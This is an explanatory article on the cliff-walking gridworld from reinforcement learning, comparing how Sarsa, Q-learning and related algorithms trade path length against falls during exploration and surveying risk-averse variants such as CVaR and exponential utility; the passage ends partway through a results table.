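# The cliff-walking gridworld: safe and optimal paths when exploration is risky

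## What is the cliff-walking task, and what do Sarsa and Q-learning do in it?

Cliff walking is a small teaching problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It is Example 6.6 in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The program has to cross a grid from one corner to another, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Sutton and Barto test two well-known algorithms on this grid, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning finds the shortest path but repeatedly falls off the cliff, whereas Sarsa settles on a longer path and collects more reward while it learns.

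### The grid

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is called the *environment*. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and ends up in a new state. In cliff walking, the state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right.

The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start (S) at the bottom left, the goal (G) at the bottom right, and ten cliff squares (C) between them. This description comes from the documentation of Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the standard software version, because Sutton and Barto give the grid's size only in a drawing.

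```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    top path
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    middle path
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    edge path
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

Every move earns −1, including the last one into the goal, except a move into the cliff, which earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. A move against the outer wall leaves the agent where it is and still earns −1. An episode, meaning one attempt at the crossing, ends only at the goal, so an agent that falls loses 100 points and has to walk the whole way again.

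The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Cliff walking has no discount, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones, unlike in many reinforcement learning problems. For an agent that never falls, the return is therefore minus the number of moves.

The agent has to climb out of the bottom row, go eleven columns to the right, and come down again. The edge path, in the row directly above the cliff, takes 1 + 11 + 1 = 13 moves. The middle path takes 2 + 11 + 2 = 15 and the top path 3 + 11 + 3 = 17, so each extra row of clearance adds two moves. The top path scores only four points less than the edge path, and the penalty for a single fall is 25 times that difference.

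### Two update rules

The agent must learn a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It starts with no map and no information about the cliff's location or the penalty for falling.

Both algorithms keep a table of estimates with one entry for each state-action pair. The agent can move from 37 squares (the 36 in the upper rows, plus the start), and each has four actions, so it uses 37 × 4 = 148 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates an *action value*, which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a specified policy. The two algorithms differ in their choice of that policy.

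The action with the highest estimate in a state is the *greedy action*. An agent that always took it might never discover a better one, so the agent needs to explore. In Sutton and Barto's example, both algorithms explore with *ε-greedy* selection, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of all four actions at random. Because the random pick can also be the greedy action, at ε = 0.1 the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time.

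After each move, both algorithms shift the entry for that move part of the way toward a fresh estimate, the target. Write S and A for the state and action just past, R for the reward, S′ for the new state and A′ for the action the agent chooses there. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry shifts, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in cliff walking. The Sarsa rule is

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) ]

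and the Q-learning rule is

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ].

The two update rules differ only in the term that follows γ. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent has chosen to take next, even if that action is exploratory. Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. When the next state is the goal, the term is zero in both.

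A single step shows how much the Sarsa and Q-learning updates can differ. In this example, the columns are numbered from 0 at the start, and the table already holds the correct values for a faultless walk along the edge. The agent steps right from column 5 to column 6 in the row above the cliff. The goal is now six moves away, so going right has a value of −6, while going down has a value of −113 (the fall, plus 13 moves from the start). Q-learning's target is −1 − 6 = −7, which matches the table's entry for the step just taken, so nothing changes. Sarsa's target is also −7 if the next action is the greedy one. But if the agent explores by choosing down, Sarsa's target is −1 − 113 = −114, and with α = 0.1 the entry for the step right from column 5 drops from −7 to −17.7, even though the agent did not fall on that step.

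Sarsa is therefore an *on-policy* method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a more random one.

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the older of the two algorithms, in a 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. In a later recollection, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes being impressed by the pole-balancing algorithm in a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson, and looking for a theory that would explain why it worked. Watkins found the framework in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a way of calculating the best policy when the whole problem is known in advance. Watkins then asked what an agent could learn in such a problem without knowing its structure, and one-step Q-learning was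 the simplest answer. The thesis only sketched a proof that the estimates converge. Peter Dayan noticed a gap in the sketch, and Dayan and Watkins closed it in a joint paper in 1992.

Sarsa came out of the same university five years later. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) called it "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning" and used it with neural networks instead of a table to steer a simulated robot to a goal among obstacles. They found it more robust on that task than the standard Q-learning update. Sutton named it Sarsa after what the update uses, in order: state, action, reward, state, action. His *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) already used the name for a whole family of methods.

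### What Sutton and Barto reported

With ε = 0.1, Q-learning made some early mistakes and then learned values that favor the edge path. Sarsa learned what Sutton and Barto describe as a "longer but safer path through the upper part of the grid". They also plotted the sum of rewards in each of 500 episodes. Sarsa's curve settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning's at roughly −50. These values are read from a plot whose axis is marked only every 25 points, so they show the approximate size of the gap but little else.

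"The upper part of the grid" could mean the middle path or the top one. Weatherwax (2005) reran the example and found that after ten thousand episodes Sarsa's greedy path was the top one, as far from the cliff as the grid allows. After ten million episodes, Q-learning's greedy path ran along the edge. Its preferred moves looked odd in parts of the grid where it had little data, but this did no harm because the agent rarely visited them.

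Sutton and Barto don't give all the details needed to reproduce the plot. They omit the step size and initial estimates for this example, and the current edition doesn't state how many runs the curves are based on. McGill University's *Lecture 10* reproduces two captions from earlier printings. According to one, the results are from a single run, "but smoothed", and the other includes the detail that the smoothing averages the reward sums of 10 successive episodes. In those printings, at least, the plot therefore shows one run of each algorithm.

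The gap also appears when results are averaged over many runs. Harm van Seijen and colleagues (2009) repeated the task with ε = 0.1 and many step sizes, averaging the first 100 episodes over 50,000 runs and the first 100,000 episodes over 10 runs. Sutton and Barto include an adapted version of these results in their current edition and read them as confirming a significant advantage for Sarsa. The missing step size matters, though. Over 100,000 episodes, Q-learning's average return was the same at every step size tested. Sarsa's came close to that of the best method in the comparison (Expected Sarsa, a variant that averages over the possible next actions) only at α = 0.1. At large step sizes, Sarsa's estimates diverged, and its long-run average return fell below its average over the first 100 episodes. A reader who implements the example with a large α and runs it for many episodes may well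 not see the textbook result.

Whether Sarsa or Q-learning does better depends on the measure. One measure is the quality of the greedy path, the route the agent would walk if it stopped exploring. The other is *online performance*, the return the agent collects during learning, including on exploratory moves and falls.

| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy path learned | top path, 17 moves | edge path, 13 moves |
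| Return on that path without exploration | −17 | −13 |
| Return per episode while learning (ε = 0.1) | about −25 | about −50 |

Q-learning's greedy path scores four points better than Sarsa's, but its online performance is about 25 points worse. When Sutton and Barto call the edge path "optimal", they mean optimal for an agent that always takes the greedy action, which neither agent does while ε stays at 0.1.

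The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that Q-learning did best in the first 100 episodes with a step size somewhat below 1, since nothing in its updates is random on this grid. Their explanation is that Q-learning first learns routes that detour away from the cliff and then improves them. Each improvement shortens the greedy path but moves it closer to the edge, so the exploring agent falls more often. Learning a little more slowly keeps the agent away from the edge for longer, which increases its reward over a short run.

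### Cliff walking as standard software

Gymnasium, a widely used open-source collection of reinforcement learning environments, includes the grid under the name CliffWalking, with the same layout and rewards as in the textbook. Gymnasium numbers the squares row by row from 0 to 47, so the start is square 36 and the goal is square 47.

Version 1 of the environment added an optional slippery cliff, which is off by default. When it is on, the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. According to EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the documentation of another package that offers the same task, the agent is equally likely to move in the intended direction or in either perpendicular one. An agent trying to move right along the edge therefore lands in the cliff one time in three. In the original task, exploration at ε = 0.1 takes it into the cliff from the same square one time in forty.

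Slipping also changes the source of the danger. In the textbook version, the agent's actions always have their intended effect, so an agent on the edge path falls only when it chooses a bad move while exploring. Slips are caused by the environment, so an agent will still slip after it has stopped exploring. This makes the option useful for testing whether Sarsa's apparent caution amounts to risk aversion.

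The "v1" in CliffWalking-v1 is the revision number of this one environment and is unrelated to Gymnasium 1.0, which came out in October 2024. Gymnasium's *Release Notes* list the update to CliffWalking's registered version under release 1.2.0, from June 2025. The environment's documentation still describes cliff walking as non-stochastic, with a transition probability that is always 1.0, but this is true only when the slippery option is off. With the option off, v1 is the same task as v0 (EnvPool treats the old name as an alias for it), so results from the two are comparable with each other but not with results from the slippery version, which is a different problem.

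## Why does Sarsa leave the edge, and when does the difference disappear?

Sarsa's estimates include the reward the agent loses through its own exploratory moves. Beside the cliff, that loss is usually larger than the reward lost by taking a detour, so Sarsa estimates a higher value for the detour.

### One step along the edge

Suppose the agent again steps right from column 5 to column 6 in the row above the cliff, with the optimal values already in the table. At ε = 0.1, the four actions on the new square contribute to Sarsa's target as follows.

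| Next action | Value | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −6 | 0.925 | −5.55 |
| Down, into the cliff | −113 | 0.025 | −2.825 |
| Up | −8 | 0.025 | −0.2 |
| Left | −8 | 0.025 | −0.2 |

The values for right and down are the same as before. Going up or left takes one move and leaves the agent seven moves from the goal, for a total of eight moves.

Q-learning's target is still −7, while Sarsa's averages −1 − 5.55 − 2.825 − 0.2 − 0.2 ≈ −9.8. Nearly all of the 2.8-point difference comes from the 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff, which is 107 points worse than the best action.

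That difference is enough to change the agent's preference. From column 5, the agent could instead go up and cross one row higher, which takes nine moves and has a value of −9. Going right has a value of −7 under Q-learning, which is better than the detour, but −9.8 under Sarsa, which is worse. At ε = 0.1, then, a single square beside the cliff already lowers the value by more than the detour's two extra moves do.

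At smaller values of ε, the risk of falling outweighs the detour only when it adds up over several squares. Each Sarsa target includes the value of the next action, so a low value on one square lowers the value of the step that leads there, then of the step before that, and so on back toward the start. At ε = 0.02, each square along the edge lowers the expected return by about half a point, so the detour is worthwhile only if at least four risky squares lie ahead. An agent near the start has ten ahead of it and should go up, but one that has strayed onto the edge close to the goal should stay there.

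### The cost of a whole crossing

The edge path passes through ten squares with the cliff directly below. At ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping down from each, so the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22% per crossing. The real chance is slightly higher, because an agent that explores to the left passes through some squares twice. The start square is also risky, since the cliff is just to its right, but every route begins there.

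When ε is small, the expected cost of falling from the edge is roughly

10 × (ε/4) × 107 ≈ 267ε points per crossing.

The middle path takes two extra moves and almost never leads to a fall when ε is small. It is therefore better than the edge path once 267ε exceeds 2, which happens at ε ≈ 0.0075. Below that level, the edge path is best even for an agent that accounts for its own exploration, and Sarsa should learn the same route as Q-learning. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of about 27 points for the edge path, compared with two for the middle path.

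The threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If the penalty for a fall were 10 points instead of 100, the threshold would be nearly 5%. A longer cliff would lower it.

The choice between the middle and top paths is much closer. On the middle path, the agent falls only if it makes at least two bad moves, typically two steps down in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 1,600 at each square, or about 0.6% per crossing, which lowers the average return by less than a point. The top path is two moves longer, but it reduces this risk and has other small advantages. An exploratory move up hits the wall and wastes one move, whereas on the middle path it wastes two. An exploratory move down wastes little time, because the agent has to come down eventually. On the middle path, the same move puts the agent on the edge, and it usually has to climb back.

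To weigh these effects together, one can set each square's value equal to the average over the four actions and solve the resulting equations for the whole grid. The approximate results for ε = 0.1 follow.

| Greedy path | Expected return per episode at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Edge | −45 to −52 |
| Middle | −20.7 |
| Top | −21.6 |

These are hand-calculated estimates, not published results. The return for the edge path is given as a range because it depends on how Q-learning breaks ties between going right and going down, which are equally good in much of the upper grid when the agent doesn't explore. The middle path is better than the top path by just under one point at ε = 0.1 and by about a tenth of a point at ε = 0.15. The top path becomes better at about ε = 0.16 and is clearly better at ε = 0.2.

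The estimate for the edge path fits the textbook curve for Q-learning, which settles at roughly −50. Sarsa's curve is at roughly −25, a few points below the estimates for the middle and top paths. That gap is plausible for an agent whose table is still changing.

### What Sarsa should learn if exploration never stops

If ε stays fixed, Sarsa converges to the best ε-greedy policy for that ε. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove this in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* for a broader class of policies, which rank the actions in each state and choose each rank with a fixed probability. They also point out that the ranking Q-learning finds is generally not the best one for an agent that has to keep exploring.

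Their example is smaller than the cliff grid, with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, the better action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the other action 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, which reverses their order. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning*, on artint.info, describes the same effect with a robot that learns to keep away from the top of a flight of stairs because an exploratory step there could be dangerous.

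If the estimates above are right, the best ε-greedy policy at ε = 0.1 follows the middle path, but Sarsa's greedy path in Weatherwax's rerun was the top one. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink toward zero, and even then a run of ten thousand episodes may be far from the limit. Weatherwax's program for the task, *learn_cw* (Weatherwax, 2007), fixes ε at 0.1, starts both tables at zero and takes the step size as an input. With a constant step size of 0.1, one choice to step off the edge lowers the entry for the preceding step by more than ten points. The middle path's lead is less than one point, so such noise could easily put the top path first. These low estimates are also corrected slowly, because an agent that has come to avoid a square rarely returns to it.

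Because step sizes are required to shrink, an agent with a fixed ε eventually learns almost nothing from exploring, even though it keeps exploring forever and sometimes falls off the cliff. Singh and colleagues call this "somewhat self-contradictory".

### Reducing exploration to zero

Sutton and Barto note that if ε were gradually reduced, both methods would converge to the optimal policy, here the edge path. As ε falls, an exploratory step down becomes less likely. In the worked update, Sarsa's average target rises from −9.8 toward −7, and once ε is below about 0.0075, the detour no longer has a higher expected return than the edge path.

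But ε must not fall too fast. If the agent stopped exploring while Sarsa's table still favored the detour, it might never find out that the edge had become the better route. Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa reaches the optimal policy under the following conditions:

- The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- In the limit, it always takes the greedy action.
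- It keeps its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.
- The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n on the nth update meets this condition.
- The rewards have finite variance.

The first two conditions are together called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". One schedule that satisfies them is ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

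Convergence under this schedule can be extremely slow. With c = 0.9, ε on a given square drops below 0.0075 after 120 visits. By then the agent has made only about five random choices there, and after a million visits it has made about 13, or roughly three for each action. The guarantee that both algorithms end up on the edge path is therefore of little use for predicting what happens in a run of 500 episodes.

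Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values even at a fixed ε of 0.1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink properly. Reducing ε improves only the agent's behavior, because it steps off the edge less often. For Sarsa, ε affects both the behavior and the values in the table.

The proofs by Singh and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1, so they don't directly cover cliff walking, which has no discount. For Q-learning without a discount, Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, add the assumption that the agent eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards. An agent with a fixed positive ε meets that condition on the cliff grid, since random moves will eventually take it to the goal. For Sarsa, a discount factor such as 0.9999 would satisfy the original proof's assumption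 without changing which path is best.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, shows the effect of ε on a variant of the task. Falling off the cliff ends the episode with a reward of −100, reaching the goal gives +50, and every other move gives −1. Jensen ran Q-learning ten times each with ε fixed at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Performance got worse as ε rose, and the agent with ε = 0 converged to the optimal policy. At ε = 0.3, Q-learning still tended to use the squares right above the cliff, while Sarsa stayed farther from the edge.

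Q-learning succeeded with no exploration at all, which Jensen attributes to this grid having only one rewarding state, so the agent can't get stuck on a lesser goal. In a second grid with two goals, worth 20 and 50, some exploration made the agent more likely to find the better one. When ε is 0 from the start, Sarsa and Q-learning don't differ, because the next action is always the greedy one and the two update rules are then the same.

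### Expected Sarsa and the step size

Sarsa's average target in the worked update is −9.8, but no single target has that value. Each one is −7, −9 or −114, depending on the next action. Expected Sarsa removes this randomness by calculating the average directly:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ Σₐ π(a|S′) Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

Here π(a|S′) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in the new state under its policy. In the example, the sum adds the contributions in the first table, so the target is −9.8 every time. The extra computation is small when there are only four actions.

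Van Seijen and colleagues tested Expected Sarsa on the cliff task in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009). Over the first 100 episodes, it collected more reward than Sarsa and Q-learning at every step size from 0.1 to 1, and it did best at a step size of 1. Over 100,000 episodes, its average return was the same at every step size. They also proved that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa.

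Expected Sarsa can use a step size of 1 in the cliff grid because the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices. It averages over those choices, so its updates have zero variance and it doesn't need a small step size to smooth out noise.

Sarsa does need that smoothing. In the worked example, its targets have a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the values on the next square stay fixed, the entry has a standard deviation of about 4 points at α = 0.1, 10 points at α = 0.5 and 17 points at α = 1. The detour lowers the return by only two points, so even at α = 0.1 the noise can temporarily change the agent's preferred route, and at large step sizes it can scramble the ranking of actions across the grid.

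In that experiment, Sarsa's estimates diverged in the long run at large step sizes, which is worse than fluctuating. Sutton and Barto explain, in a discussion of the results reproduced by McGill University, that Sarsa does well in the long run only with a small step size, which makes its short-term performance poor.

Expected Sarsa also helps to explain why Sarsa leaves the edge. Its targets don't have the noise that a few unlucky falls can add to Sarsa's, and it keeps Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning. The detour is therefore the right response to the average penalty from exploring. If π in the formula is the greedy policy instead of the one the agent follows, the sum reduces to the highest action value, and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

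### An off-policy method that avoids the edge

Off-policy methods can also stay away from the edge, as G-learning does. It is off-policy because the policy in its updates differs from the ε-greedy policy that the agent follows. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) designed it, in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, to stop Q-learning from committing too early to whichever action looks best.

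Where Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, G-learning uses a softer quantity. With four actions and no prior knowledge about which is best, it is

(1/β) log [ ¼ Σₐ exp(β Q(S′, a)) ].

The parameter β starts near zero, where the formula gives the plain average of the four values, as if the agent moved at random. β grows during learning, and as it becomes very large, the formula approaches the maximum and G-learning turns into Q-learning. In the worked example, the target for the step along the edge is about −35 when β is close to zero and −9.4 when β is 0.25, and it approaches −7 as β keeps growing.

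The formula in effect penalizes the agent for being selective about its actions. The penalty is higher beside the cliff, where the agent has to rule out going down, than farther away, where any action is acceptable. At β = 0.25, it is 2.4 points on the edge square in the example and 0.9 on the square above. Early in learning, G-learning therefore favors routes away from the cliff, even though its targets don't depend on how often the agent explores.

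Fox and colleagues compared G-learning with Q-learning and Expected Sarsa on a milder cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −5 for a fall. They used a discount factor of 0.95, and the agents explored with ε = 0.1. Over 250,000 iterations, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa and approached the correct values faster than either other method. β grew by one millionth per iteration, so it reached only 0.25 by the end. The results therefore describe the early phase, in which G-learning still favors the detour.

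G-learning also responds differently from Sarsa to the size of the penalty. If the value of stepping down in the worked example were −1,000 instead of −113, Sarsa's average target would drop from −9.8 to about −32. G-learning's target at β = 0.25 would stay at −9.4, because stepping down already contributes almost nothing to the sum at −113.

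## Is Sarsa's caution the same as risk aversion?

Sarsa's caution is not risk aversion. A risk-averse agent gives up some expected return to avoid bad outcomes, and Sarsa never does this. It leaves the edge only when its own exploration makes the detour better on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls the expected-return criterion risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean of the return.

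Sarsa and a risk-averse agent can behave differently when ε is small but not zero. At ε = 0.005, ε is too low for Sarsa to leave the edge, but about one crossing in 80 still includes a fall. These falls lower the average return by about 1.3 points per crossing, which is less than the two points lost by taking the detour. A risk-averse agent might well take the detour anyway to avoid a loss of more than 100. At ε = 0, an agent on the edge path never falls, so neither kind of agent has a reason to leave it.

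### Slips matter to Q-learning too

Q-learning's target leaves out exploratory moves but includes the effect of slips, because it contains the reward the agent received and depends on the square it landed on.

Suppose that when the agent steps right from column 5 along the edge, the environment pushes it into the cliff with probability p. Q-learning's target is −7 when the step succeeds and −113 when it fails, so the average is −7 − 106p. If the same slip can happen on all ten squares above the cliff, the expected loss is about 1,070p points per crossing. The two-move detour is better once p exceeds about 0.19%, and Q-learning should then leave the edge, even though it is still risk-neutral.

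The one-in-three chance of a fall under Gymnasium's slippery option is far above that threshold, so an agent that stays away from the edge there may just have learned the average returns. A test for risk aversion needs slips that are rare or mild enough that the riskier path still has the higher expected return, or nearly so. An agent that has learned accurate values and still takes the detour must then be optimizing something other than the mean.

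### Planning for the worst case

The most extreme form of risk aversion judges each action by its worst possible outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a counterpart of Q-learning for this criterion, called Q̂-learning. Its rule is

Q̂(S, A) ← min { Q̂(S, A), R + γ maxₐ Q̂(S′, a) }.

The update uses no step size and no averaging. An entry can only go down, so the table has to start with values that are too high. One slip into the cliff lowers the entry permanently, whether slips happen one time in three or one time in a million.

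García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's that shows the appeal of the worst-case criterion. Leaving out a later reward that is the same for both policies, the first has an expected return of 311 and a worst outcome of 44, while the second has 310 for both. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first because its expected return is one point higher.

On the textbook grid, however, Q̂-learning should learn the edge path, which risk-neutral Sarsa avoids, even though Q̂-learning is the most risk-averse of these learners. Every move on this grid has only one possible outcome, so the worst outcome is also the expected one. Q̂-learning therefore learns the same values as Q-learning, provided the table starts at zero and the agent tries every action often enough.

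Slips change this result. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 in a stochastic cliff world, with the agent always taking the greedy action, and found it so pessimistic that it did more harm than good. This is probably because the agent can slip on any square, so every route has a bad worst case. Two slips in a row can take the agent from the middle path into the cliff, and three can take it there from the top path. In the worst case, this happens on every attempt.

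Gaskett proposed a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ ( (1 − β) maxₐ Q(S′, a) + β minₐ Q(S′, a) ) − Q(S, A) ].

(The survey omits the final −Q(S, A), which the rule needs to converge.) With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. As β rises, the rule gives more weight to the worst action in the next state.

β-pessimistic Q-learning takes the minimum over the agent's own actions, whereas Heger's minimum is over what the environment might do. Its update rule is Expected Sarsa for an agent that takes the best action with probability 1 − β and the worst with probability β. In the worked example from the textbook grid, β = 0.025 gives a target of −9.7, almost the same as Sarsa's average of −9.8 at ε = 0.1. The method can therefore leave the edge even without slips, for much the same reason as Sarsa.

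At β = 0.5 the target drops to −60.5, as if the agent expected to make the worst possible move every second step. In Gaskett's experiments, this setting was as pessimistic as Heger's Q̂-learning, although the agent sometimes reached the goal, which it never did with Q̂-learning.

### Exponential utility and CVaR

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) say in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case criterion is usually too restrictive. Two other criteria account for how likely bad outcomes are, and each has a parameter that sets the degree of caution.

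The first is exponential utility. For a random return R and a parameter θ > 0, it can be written as

Uθ(R) = −(1/θ) log E[ exp(−θR) ].

The exponential gives low returns extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into points. Uθ approaches the expected return as θ approaches zero, and the worst-case return as θ grows. For small θ, Uθ is roughly the mean return minus θ/2 times the variance. Researchers also call Uθ the entropic risk measure, and some give θ the opposite sign.

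The second is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. At level α, which here is a fraction of outcomes and not a step size, it is

CVaRα(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[ max(y − R, 0) ] }.

The best y is the cutoff for the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the agent has stopped exploring but has a 0.1% chance of slipping into the cliff from each of the ten squares along the edge. About 1% of edge crossings then include a fall. The edge path returns −13 without a fall and about −120 with one. The middle path returns −15, if we ignore the tiny chance of a fall from there.

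| Criterion | Edge path | Middle path | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −14.1 | −15 | edge |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.01 | −14.9 | −15 | edge |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.02 | −16.6 | −15 | middle |
| CVaR, worst 5% of outcomes | −34.4 | −15 | middle |

The CVaR figure averages one fall with four safe crossings. Under exponential utility, the better path changes at θ ≈ 0.011, and the middle path has the better CVaR at every α below about 0.53. Sarsa with no exploration would take the edge path here, and so would Q-learning.

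CVaR is easier to interpret than θ but harder to optimize, because the best next move may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a table indexed only by squares doesn't record. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) points out that exponential utility is the only nonlinear criterion of this kind for the total return that can be calculated backward from the goal, one step at a time, as ordinary values can. A common workaround for CVaR is to apply it at every step instead of once to the whole return. This *dynamic* or nested risk measure can produce very different behavior.

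### Cliffs rebuilt to test risk aversion

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 4 × 12 grid but changes the dangers. The slip probability is 0.02 in the row above the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row, and the penalty for a fall is 30 points. Because slips are so likely in the middle row, the choice is mainly between the edge and the top. The discount factor of 0.9 keeps the extra penalty for the detour small. A walk without slips loses 7.5 points along the edge and 8.3 along the top.

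They trained each method for 500 episodes with ten random seeds. Q-learning and an almost risk-neutral learner with exponential utility (θ = 0.0001) both favored the short route near the cliff. At θ = 10, both of the exponential-utility algorithms they tested favored routes farther from the cliff. Since Q-learning favored the short route, that route probably had the higher expected return, as the test requires.

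But θ = 10 is an extreme setting for penalties of this size. By the formula above, a 2% chance of losing 30 points counts as a certain loss of about 29.6. The experiment compares an agent that is nearly indifferent to risk with one that plans for something close to the worst case, and provides little evidence about the settings in between.

Luo and Delage (2026) designed the grid in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* so that the risk-neutral and risk-averse routes differ. Sideways moves in the row directly above the cliff have a 20% chance of ending in the cliff. One row higher, sideways moves on six of the squares have a 10% chance of sliding the agent down to the row above the cliff. An agent that falls loses 100 points, and the episode ends. This middle row is the best route for a risk-neutral agent, while a longer path avoids the slides.

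Their method learns action values and a separate policy, and it applies a risk measure at every step, either CVaR with α = 0.1 or the expectile, a kind of lopsided average. With the expectile setting they used, a result worse than the current estimate counts 19 times as much as one better by the same amount. Both versions learned to take the longer path, as did an earlier expectile method, which needed more training.

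The agents may have been avoiding delays more than falls. Only sideways moves slide, so an agent that slides out of the middle lane can climb back safely, losing about two moves. Over six squares, it would lose roughly 1.2 points on average this way, less than it would lose by moving up another row. But the slide is exactly the worst 10% of outcomes, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is strongly risk-averse in the strict sense, valuing each of those moves as if the slide were certain.

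Luo and Delage also had to decide what to do about exploration. Their target has the form

ρ [ R + γ Σₐ π(a|S′) Q(S′, a) ],

where ρ is the risk measure. Inside the brackets is Expected Sarsa's average over the agent's own actions, while ρ handles the randomness of the environment. They kept exploration out of ρ because a risk-averse agent that treated its own exploration as a danger might explore too little. If ρ is the plain expectation, the formula reduces to Expected Sarsa, which has no risk aversion at all.

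Marthe and colleagues studied planning, in which the slip probabilities are known in advance. Their agent has 15 steps, loses half a point for a fall, and earns between half a point and one point at the goal, with more for arriving sooner. Its moves sometimes go in a random direction (the paper gives the probability as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another). They calculated the best policy for every degree of risk aversion up to θ = 10. At θ = 5 the agent takes the safe path, but at θ = 10 it stays away from the cliff and doesn't try to reach the goal.

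The agent prefers whichever option has the lower average of exp(−θR). If it stays put, its return is zero, so the average is 1. If it crosses with a 3.7% chance of a fall, the falls add about 5.5 to the average at θ = 10, which makes crossing worse than staying put. At θ = 5 they add only 0.45, and crossing is better. On the textbook grid, where the agent loses a point for each step it waits, refusing to cross would be a bad choice for any agent.

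Moderate risk aversion helped only slightly on this grid. The risk-neutral policy fell in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 3.7% for the best risk-averse policy. The average of the worst 5% of returns rose from −0.43 to −0.37.

Nested risk measures did far worse. One, which minimized the probability of a low return at each step, produced a policy that always fell. Nested CVaR and related measures led to a fall at least half the time. Luo and Delage succeeded with dynamic CVaR, but their grid has a path without slides. Where every square is slippery, pessimism at each step may make a fall look unavoidable on every route, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing between them. Q̂-learning probably failed in Gaskett's world for a similar reason.

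Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have found risk aversion that doesn't lower the mean return. Each move on their grid goes in the wrong direction 9% of the time. A fall loses the agent between 0.5 and 0.9 points and sends it to a fixed square, and reaching the goal earns 2 points. They optimized entropic value at risk (EVaR), a cautious lower bound on CVaR calculated from exponential utility. In 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for α = 0.2 had a mean return of 1.92. The policy for α = 0.6, which should be less cautious, had a mean of −0.074.

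The second policy is unlikely to be optimal for its own criterion, though. EVaR never exceeds the mean, so that policy scores at most −0.074. The more cautious policy had a positive return in every simulated episode, so its score at α = 0.6 should be well above zero. The gap looks more like a failure to find the best policy for α = 0.6 than a benefit of risk aversion.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, modify Sarsa itself. At each square, they turn the estimated action values into one distribution over the actions and the update targets into another. They then use optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement of probability, to measure how much each action contributes to the mismatch. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − βU(s, a), where U is that contribution and β sets its weight.

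Their cliff has traps instead of slips. An agent that enters the trap region moves down into the cliff whatever action it takes. The agent loses 49 points for a fall and gains 101 for reaching the goal. The results below are for the smaller grid with few traps.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 72.5 | 36.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-learning | 74.6 | 28.5 | 61.5 |
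| Risk-averse Sarsa | 88.0 | 10.7 | 21.7 |

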